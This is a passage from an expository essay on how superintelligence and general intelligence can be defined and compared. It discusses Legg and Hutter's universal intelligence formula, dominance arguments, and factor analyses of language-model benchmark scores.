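Chess shows how much time matters. With enough paper, Emma could work through a chess program by hand and play the same moves. Suppose the program examines a million positions a second and Emma needs a minute for each. One second of the program's computation would take her nearly two years without sleep, and a two-minute move would take her about 228 years. She could play like the program in principle, but she would not live long enough to finish that move. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if brains are approximately universal, people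 have limited time, memory and attention.

In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another LessWrong discussion, one commenter argues that limits of quantity can amount to limits of kind, since only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. Another adds that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it, because someone could build a computer that simulated a human being in perfect detail and still not understand the person. This commenter allows that extra hardware might eventually become part of one's own mind. But that mind would be much larger than any human mind today, so saying that we could understand something in principle would mean only that we could become something that understood it.

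Deutsch's conclusion also leaves more room for superintelligence than it seems to. It counts against at most one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, a mind that is better than ours in quality, and not against a mind that is only faster or a collective one. A machine that thought like a human but a million times faster could easily outperform people in nearly every field, at least until people upgraded themselves to match.

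Hassabis and Deutsch share the premise, partly due to Deutsch, that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. A few critics reject it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible. If they are right about people, the argument from universality fails. But a machine can outperform people without modelling them, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess. Their conclusion therefore also depends on their claim that no model will ever cope with open-ended, changing environments. The performance of machines in such environments is better evidence about that claim than the theory of computation is.

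### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of AGI, and they begin by sorting existing definitions by two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find a fault in every rival definition. The table gives four of their examples, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, which measures average success across all computable environments.

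| Definition | Do or learn? | Which tasks? | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Do | Anything computable | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Hassabis's AGI | Do | Nearly any cognitive task humans can do | Inconsistent, because human abilities are not general |
| OpenAI's AGI | Do | Most economically valuable work | No way to assess it without endless tests |
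| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Learn | A human-like range | Inconsistent, because he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |

The charge of inconsistency depends on a very strict reading of "general". A general store can be called general without selling everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a field, because people who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. This is a sensible warning about goals, but it does not make the definitions inconsistent.

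Their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, belongs under "learn" and "anything important". It is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Unlike AGI as Hassabis defines it, such a system would not need to have all these skills at once.

This goal is clear, but it has some of the faults they find in other definitions. They don't specify what makes a task useful, which is the same problem Bostrom has with his "domains of interest". Speed is easy to measure for one skill, but an overall speed would again depend on how someone weighted the skills. It also depends on whether speed is measured in hours or experience, since AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned in few hours but needed a large number of games. And a system that could learn to beat people at everything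 they do would be general by most people's standards, including Hassabis's.

Bostrom's superintelligence would go under "do" and "anything important". The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to it because his definition doesn't assume that humans are general. It requires only that a machine greatly outperform humans, which is possible whether humans are specialists or generalists.

LeCun does not think the limits of human intelligence are a reason to doubt superintelligence. He told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that he prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" to AGI because it involves no assumption about the nature of human intelligence. If anything, his view of people makes superhuman machines easier to imagine. A $30 gadget can beat people at chess, so they are unlikely to be close to the limit of what is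 possible at everything else.

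## Can all minds be ranked on one scale?

A cheap chess computer beats nearly everyone at chess and can do nothing else. Most people would still call its owner more intelligent, so they must give chess little weight compared with everything else a person can do. Ranking all minds on one scale requires choosing a weight for every task. The theory of computation seems to offer a neutral way to choose the weights, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used it to write a formula for intelligence.

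### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses many psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. The environment also sends the agent a reward, a number for how well things are going, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

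In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If each coin landed heads 90 per cent of the time, two heads would come up in 81 per cent of throws, and a good agent would notice and switch to guessing two. Nobody tells the agent about the bias, so its reward depends on learning as well as on the skill it starts with.

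The formula combines an agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
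- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and they point out that IQ tests reward the same preference. (Unequal weights also mean that the "no free lunch" theorem does not apply.)

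Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure. If the coin game takes 20 bits to describe and chess takes 1,000, the coin game counts 2^980 times as much as chess, a number with 296 digits. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that just records which actions have paid off. They are content with this because they want to measure generality. But law and medicine are also far more complicated than guessing coins, so success at either would add almost nothing to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how well a person would score, and wonder whether some learning programs might come close.

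The formula does not measure what happens inside the agent. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, whatever those turn out to be. They accept that an impossibly large table of prepared answers would be highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments, whereas it would have no intelligence under Chollet's definition. The formula is therefore compatible with both the faculty view and the product view. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an imaginary program that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score.

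### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Legg and Hutter also helped write *From AGI to ASI*, the Google DeepMind report, which places machines on a continuum of these scores with AIXI at the end. In the report, an AGI is roughly as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain of human activity. The report describes its use of the score as "not literal", and nobody has measured where people or machines fall on the continuum. The report uses the continuum mainly to explain why it does not need an exact boundary between AGI and superintelligence.

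The report also gives a more concrete standard. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should take no more than about a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work in about a year. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Otherwise, they could build a superintelligence themselves and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever qualify.

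This standard is extremely demanding but clear, and it does not use the formula. It requires comparing the machine with the experts on one problem at a time, so nobody has to weigh chess against law. The formula matters only to the further claim that all intelligent systems lie on one continuum, which is harder to defend.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program for chess could be very short. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", a universal computer that serves as the language. Any universal computer can simulate any other by using a translation program, so changing the machine changes each length by at most the length of a translator. But even a 10-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

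Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is 1 bit long and the shortest for the card game is 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are swapped. The table shows the results of three agents.

| Agent | Maze | Card game | Total if the maze counts 1/2 and the card game 1/8 | Total if the maze counts 1/8 and the card game 1/2 |
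|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2625 | 0.4875 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.594 | 0.594 |

A is more intelligent than B on the first machine and less intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed. A scores higher than B whenever the maze has more than 7/6 the weight of the card game. C scores higher than both on either machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem can be arbitrarily bad. They describe an environment in which one first move brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. If a reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards.

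Even AIXI can score badly. It uses a reference machine to decide how likely each environment is, and a badly chosen machine can make it assign a very high probability to the idea that any departure from some fixed routine will end all reward forever. AIXI then avoids the risk of departing from the routine, so it never finds out whether the idea is true. Measured on a different machine, this version of AIXI can score barely above the minimum. On some machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence, Hutter's own measure, is "entirely subjective".

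Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are contrived. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had noted that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected little difference between simple machines when the agents were highly capable. That may be true, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could allow only machines with short translators to some approved machine, but someone would still have to choose the approved one. The formula is therefore probably reliable when one agent is far better than another in most environments, but not when each has large strengths that the other lacks. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggests training systems on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This is sensible advice for engineers, but someone has to decide which sources are interesting, so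 the weights are no longer neutral.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) challenge the preference for simplicity itself. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they say they know of no serious reason to think that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they point out that people disagree about what is simple. They go a little too far, since experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that real data is usually much simpler than random data. But those experiments support only a general preference for simplicity, not the specific rule that each extra bit should halve an environment's weight.

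In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects to giving software a score at all, because a program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and the world it acts in. For example, a chess program that wins on a fast computer may run out of time on a slow one. Bennett compares the idea of an intelligent program to Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. He wants researchers to assess the program, its hardware and its surroundings together.

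In a later survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), he calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, whereas his earlier paper compared learning methods by weighting all tasks as equally likely. He argued that any other assumption would imply that the environment prefers some goals. But the earlier comparison still relies on weights, and which tasks they apply to depends on the vocabulary someone uses to describe them.

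### Dominance

Agent C beats A and B under any weights, as long as both environments have positive weight. Its total exceeds A's by 0.05 times the weight of the maze plus 0.75 times the weight of the card game, which is always positive. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Decision theorists use the same relation to compare actions. Dominitz and Manski report a near-consensus that nobody should knowingly choose a dominated action, but no consensus on how to choose among the rest.

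If "more intelligent than" means dominance, it works like "ancestor of". A woman's grandmother is her ancestor, but neither she nor her cousin is an ancestor of the other. Similarly, there is no fact about which of A and B is more intelligent until someone chooses weights. The phrase therefore has no meaning that covers every pair of minds, though it still has a clear meaning for C and A. Defining superintelligence requires only a comparison between a machine and human beings, not a ranking of every possible mind.

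Dominance works only if the list of tasks is limited. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for every agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. Legg and Hutter give an example of an environment that favours the stupid. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, until the thirteenth, when the man shoots anyone who says yes. A sensible person will have learned to say yes by then, but someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

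*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can do better than it in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter's proof also shows that every agent has this property, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, because AIXI starts without the useful knowledge of our world that Google's driving software has.

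Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" limits the list as dominance requires. *From AGI to ASI* considers a similar limit, to tasks of "current and future human interest", and warns that a strict version would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. Losing those guarantees seems acceptable, since people want to know what a machine could do in this world, not in one that rewards mistakes.

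Even with a limited list, dominance is rare between equals, but it becomes common when one side is much better. If two systems are equally likely to win at each of 20 independent tasks, the chance that one of them wins all 20 is about 1 in 524,000. If one of them has a 99 per cent chance of winning each task, it will win all 20 about 82 per cent of the time. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a single best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting", but a superintelligence would be much better than people by definition, so its dominance over them would not be rare.

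### Kelly's squirrel and Felten's centre fielder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He wrote that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, yet its mind is dim in other ways. He rejected the common picture of intelligence as something like loudness that someone can keep turning up.

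The computer scientist Ed Felten soon replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He accepted that intelligence might have many dimensions but denied that this made the comparison meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten, because they all easily beat him at every skill involved. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way.

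This is the argument from dominance, and it refutes Kelly's claim as he stated it. It does not rank the professionals against each other, since one may run faster while another hits harder. Supporters of a single scale may not like Felten's other conclusion, that if intelligence has many dimensions, machines will overtake us in one dimension after another rather than at a single moment.

A reader objected in the comments that we know which skills make up centre fielding but do not know the components of intelligence. This matters less than it seems to, because researchers can compare how well a machine and people do at chemistry, law and translation without a theory of the mental abilities involved. The reader also doubted that anyone could measure intellectual skills as objectively as baseball skills, and that doubt is harder to answer.

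Kelly has a second argument, which Felten's example does not address. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he expects specialists to outperform generalists. He writes that machines as a class have long surpassed people at running, lifting and cutting, but that no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of AI, predicting that "no one entity will do all we do better". This is a forecast about whether such an entity will exist, so it assumes that the idea of one is coherent. Whether the forecast comes true also depends on whether a coordinated collection of specialists counts as one entity.

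### Counting domains and measuring "greatly"

Unlike Good's definition, Bostrom's "virtually all domains" allows some exceptions, so anyone who applies it needs a way to count domains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) illustrates Bostrom's definition with a diagram of 20 domains, in which the superintelligence beats humans in all but three. Winning 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, might pass for "virtually all". But if someone splits each of the three exceptions into ten smaller domains, the same machine wins 17 out of 47, or 36 per cent. If they instead split each of the other 17 domains into ten, it wins 170 out of 173, or 98 per cent.

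Nobody has a correct way to divide intellectual life into domains, so some machines will count as superintelligent on one list of domains and not on another. This is a serious problem for borderline cases. It shrinks as the tasks at which humans still do better become fewer and less important, and it disappears if no such tasks remain, because a machine that outperforms humans at every small task will also outperform them in any larger domain made up of those tasks.

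"Greatly" raises a separate problem, because it requires a measure within each domain. If a doctor diagnoses 98 per cent of patients correctly and a machine 99.9 per cent, the machine is ahead by less than two percentage points but makes only a twentieth as many mistakes. The kind of mistake also matters. If the doctor's errors are near misses while the machine occasionally recommends something absurd and fatal, the machine may not be the better doctor, despite its better average.

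Some domains also have a ceiling. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could be much better at it. Dominitz and Manski give a more important example, election polling. Response rates to American election polls are now commonly below 2 per cent, and the answers of those who respond cannot by themselves show how the others will vote. Asking more people does not help if the response rate stays the same. A superintelligence might look for other evidence, but with only the poll it would have to make assumptions, just as a human statistician does. Anyone who applies Bostrom's definition should therefore leave out domains in which nobody could do much better than people already do, or count them among the exceptions.

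The standard in *From AGI to ASI* partly solves the problem of defining "greatly" by measuring superiority in experts and years. These units work for both designing a bridge and proving a theorem. They work less well where extra people add little, as in writing a sonnet. The paper allows for this by letting the human side use its best individual instead of a group, but someone still has to judge which sonnet is better.

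### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that all minds can be ranked in a single order. They argue against what they call the linear model, in which AI advances from narrow systems to superintelligence and must pass through human-level intelligence on the way. They think neither human-level intelligence nor superintelligence is a well-defined point on such a path.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that "human level" is a poor benchmark. It shifts over time, as when people stopped treating chess as a sign of great intelligence once machines had mastered it. They call it arbitrary too, and ask why apes, which are presumably intelligent in a general way despite being unable to spell, should not be the standard. Humans have their own blind spots, since they have tiny working memories, reason badly about abstract propositions, and would fail at nearly all their goals in the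 deep sea or interstellar space.

These are good reasons not to treat the human level as a natural dividing line, but they do little to weaken the idea of superintelligence. People compare machines with humans because they are humans and want to know whether machines will outdo them. A definition can also deal with the shifting human standard by fixing a date, as DeepMind's does with 2010.

Their deeper objection is that "general intelligence" may not refer to a single phenomenon. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, but it may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. A theorist who leaves vision out of general intelligence also leaves out a large part of human thinking, but if vision is included, somebody has to decide how much it counts. This problem applies to any total score, including Legg and Hutter's, but not to a task-by-task comparison.

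Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the linear model with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do and inwardly familiar if it works as we do. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either because its construction, history and goals are different. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. For example, an image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways people can't see.

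On the linear model, one such blunder would show that the classifier was far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it with an optical illusion, which people often experience without anyone concluding that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people. This caution is useful both to sceptics, who tend to cite blunders, and to enthusiasts, who tend to cite test results.

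Chilson and Schwitzgebel borrow the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant systems" for machines with uneven abilities, which they consider more likely than a superintelligence. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our minds and machines differ in construction. But a difference in construction is only a reason to expect uneven abilities, not a reason to expect that the weakest of them will fall below ours. A machine might be twice as good as any person at reading faces and a million times faster at arithmetic. Its abilities would be very uneven and its methods might be strange, but it would still be better than us at both. We would have to study actual systems to learn whether the gaps in machines' abilities will close, because we can't infer that from the argument against the linear model.

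### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but they don't think intelligence is a simple scalar, a quantity that a single number can express. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's website, they accept that intelligence is not like a fluid that researchers can keep pumping out of the ground, that more computing power will not always produce it, and that more of it may not always bring more power.

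They deny that this helps the critic. Animal intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale either, yet humans have gone to the Moon and chimpanzees have not. A similarly large gap could open between machines and people, even without a single scale to measure it.

This seems right, and chimpanzees also show why "virtually all" is better than "all". In 2007 the psychologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was better than university students at remembering where numerals had briefly appeared on a screen. Later, people who practised the task did about as well. Even if Ayumu had kept his lead, hardly anyone would have doubted that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, because the exception is so small compared with everything that only humans can do.

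The comparison does less to explain where such a gap comes from, since much of what separates people from chimpanzees seems to be accumulated culture. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because their argument depends only on the size of the gap. But the comparison leaves open whether machines would surpass us because each had a better mind or because a great many of them worked together and shared what they learned.

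## Do AI systems have one general ability?

Researchers can test the faculty view and the product view on AI systems as well as on people. AI systems are in some ways easier to study, because developers know how large a model is and what text they trained it on, and they can change either and test again. Long before today's language models, AI researchers were arguing about whether competence comes mainly from knowledge or from general methods.

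### The knowledge principle and the Bitter Lesson

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued that a program must know "a great deal about the world in which it operates" to perform a complex task well. They called this the Knowledge Principle. Feigenbaum had helped to develop expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists such as doctors. They thought that a program facing an unexpected situation must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with knowledge from distant fields, and that a program with little knowledge could do neither.

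Lenat acted on this principle by building Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge. By 1995, the project had taken a person-century of work, and its staff had written about a million statements by hand (Lenat 1995, *CYC*). Cyc found some practical uses, but it never came close to the general ability with language that models now have.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, and this often helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that use it, such as search and learning, eventually outperform those programs by a large margin. In Sutton's account of computer chess, researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov using massive search.

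Language models are now the usual example of the Bitter Lesson, since nobody programmed them with rules of grammar. But they do not refute the Knowledge Principle, which is about what a competent program must know, not how it should acquire that knowledge. A model that gives good tax advice has learned a lot about tax. Lenat and Feigenbaum may have been right that competence requires knowledge but wrong to expect people to type it in. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that it was unclear whether language models illustrate his lesson, because they use massive computation but also take in a huge amount of human knowledge.

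The dispute therefore only loosely matches the one between the faculty and product views. A general learning method exists before any particular knowledge, as a faculty would, but it can do very little until someone supplies data.

### Alexander on strength

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander used Sutton's essay to defend the concept of intelligence against the charge that people who worry about superintelligence believe in a mysterious essence. Alexander, who had earlier compared "intelligent" with "fast" while writing as Yvain, thinks intelligence exists in the same fuzzy way as most things we have words for, because concepts are "bundles of useful correlations".

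His example is strength. If someone says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, they mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things and so on. These abilities usually go together, so one word can replace the list. Like Felten with his centre fielders, Alexander accepts that such a word cannot rank everyone. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Alexander points out that scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, almost as closely as the grip strength of a person's two hands (0.76).

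He then argues that this view of intelligence has produced better AI. For years, he writes, fashionable researchers treated belief in general intelligence as a mistake, like thinking that a car is made of horsepower and needs no pistons. OpenAI ignored them and built what he calls a giant blob of intelligence. A larger network with a cleverer arrangement and more training data does better at a wide variety of tasks, which is why GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both mathematics and verbal reasoning.

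This is a good defence of the word, and it does not require intelligence to be a faculty. Alexander lists schooling, health and practice at taking tests, as well as features of the brain, among the reasons human abilities are correlated. But he accepts that "strength" would be a worthless concept if its components were uncorrelated, so the usefulness of "intelligence" for machines depends on evidence that their abilities are correlated too. A crane can lift far more than Tyson but cannot open a jar, and the mental abilities that go together in humans might likewise be separate in machines.

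### One factor in the scores of language models

Researchers have looked for such correlations by treating each AI model as a test-taker. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. The next year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced models' scores to a few dimensions and used them to predict performance on other tasks, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

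Ilić and Gignac ran a larger early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models listed on a public website in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests covering reading, school mathematics, common sense, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, whereas tests given to people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

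Four studies from 2026 found an even more dominant common factor:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten widely known tests.
- *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in six domains.
- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, combined academic tests with four that imitate paid professional work or tasks for agents.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models, of which 19 had taken all five tests in the main analysis.

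| Study | Models | Measures | Variation that the first factor or component accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, g accounts for only about 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test scores. Two of the AI studies took their scores from the same website, Artificial Analysis, so the studies are not fully independent. In the creativity study, the factor shrank only slightly, to 77 per cent, when the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning. Either creative ability in models is partly separate from reasoning, or the reasoning measure did not capture some of what the models had in common.

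*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) went further, combining 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale. Models often can't be compared directly, because developers stop using old tests once they become too easy. But if models P and Q took one test, and Q and R took another, P and R can be compared through Q. The method gives each model a capability score, and each test a difficulty and a number for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. This is a sensible way to track progress, but it assumes a single scale. A good fit shows that one number summarises the scores well, which doesn't establish that one ability produced them.

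The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule for when to stop adding them. Aviya Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight, using 60 models and 44 tests. Zhu therefore hid each of the four professional and agent tests in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. With some prediction methods, the average did better than the three factors. So one number describes these models quite well for most practical purposes.

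### What the common factor could be

A larger language model trained on more text can store more facts about both history and chemistry without having a general ability that it applies to both. Similarly, a large supermarket usually stocks more kinds of both cheese and wine than a small one. Across a thousand shops, the two numbers would correlate strongly because both depend on floor space, even though no shop has a general ability to stock things.

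Size explains part of the pattern. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's general factor score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Scores rose fastest up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 kinds of task and found that one factor accounted for 72 per cent of their shared variation. Kearns concludes that this factor looks like a proxy for model size. That seems too strong, since size accounted for a little under half of the variation in the factor, and removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

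Kearns's results also depend heavily on how scores are treated. When the analysis allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of a test, three factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of about 41, 36 and 14 per cent. These three factors were nearly the same whether or not the analysis included model size.

Developers of leading models now rarely publish their size, so Zhu used release dates instead. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which by itself makes scores on all the tests correlate. Removing this trend means predicting each model's score from its release date and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The remaining correlations show whether models that are unusually good at mathematics for their date are also unusually good at programming. With the trend removed, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5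 to 59.6 per cent, though the sample was too small to rule out no change. In Krakauer's main analysis, the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Both adjustments may remove too much, because if newer models have more of some general ability, subtracting the effect of the date also subtracts part of that ability.

Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their test scores may also correlate because of shared data rather than a shared mechanism. Companies also prepare their models for the tests they know other people will use, and a company with a large budget can prepare for all of them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that factor analysis cannot rule out such alternative causes in AI, just as it cannot in people.

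Krakauer also argues that skills trade off against one another, because seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative after he removed the common factor. The method itself probably produced most of this pattern. The five tests contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, the correlations would average about −0.25 even if no skill interfered with any other, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The positive correlations that remained, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

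He also reports that the common factor was weaker among models released between April and September 2024 than among those of the previous year, and attributes this to companies specialising. That may be right, but he had only seven models from each period.

Spearman could only guess at mental energy, but AI researchers can name some of the common causes, such as size, data and computing power, which developers can increase. But these causes are compatible with both views. On the faculty view, a bigger network has more capacity to think, and on the product view, it has learned more.

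### Artificial achievement

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) doubted that AI systems had shown intelligence at all. They defined human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve new goals through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's capacity to achieve new goals through computation. They distinguished intelligence from achievement, which is what someone attains in a particular field through instruction or practice. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has studied for it, so the exam measures achievement. Developers often train AI systems on material that appears in the tests, and Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the systems had shown "artificial achievement", and perhaps expertise, much more clearly than artificial intelligence.

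They also redefine artificial general intelligence as the shared variation in different systems' scores, to match the use of "general intelligence" in psychology. Oddly, a collection of very weak models could then show general intelligence, just as researchers have found a general factor in dogs, but one brilliant machine considered alone could not, because correlations require differences between systems. The definition is useful for studying a population of models, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular machine is superintelligent.

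The distinction between achievement and intelligence is more useful, though some philosophers think it matters less than Gignac and Szodorai suggest. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current systems already have general intelligence. Against the complaint that language models learn slowly, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two players are equally competent, but the comparison doesn't address the view that intelligence is the ability to learn.

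In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that how a system produces its answers also matters. A good answer is better evidence of intelligence in a person with no phone to consult than in a machine that a large team of engineers built to give good answers. This is a fair point about evidence, but it is somewhat weaker when none of the engineers knew the answer.

In November 2026, AI produced such an answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used its model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. The proof is written for Lean, a program that checks mathematics step by step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean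 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had a proof before, so the training data cannot have contained one, and the problem was new in the sense that Gignac and Szodorai require. Recent models have also succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is further evidence that they can do more than repeat what they have learned.

Practice must still have contributed a great deal, since developers train models intensively on mathematics. But human mathematicians also practise for years on problems with known answers before they solve a new one. A new proof therefore shows both intelligence and achievement. So although Gignac and Szodorai's 2024 conclusion was reasonable for the systems they discussed, it no longer fits the best ones.

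### Hard proofs and easy questions

The same month, Kelly and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and don't show how badly it can do.

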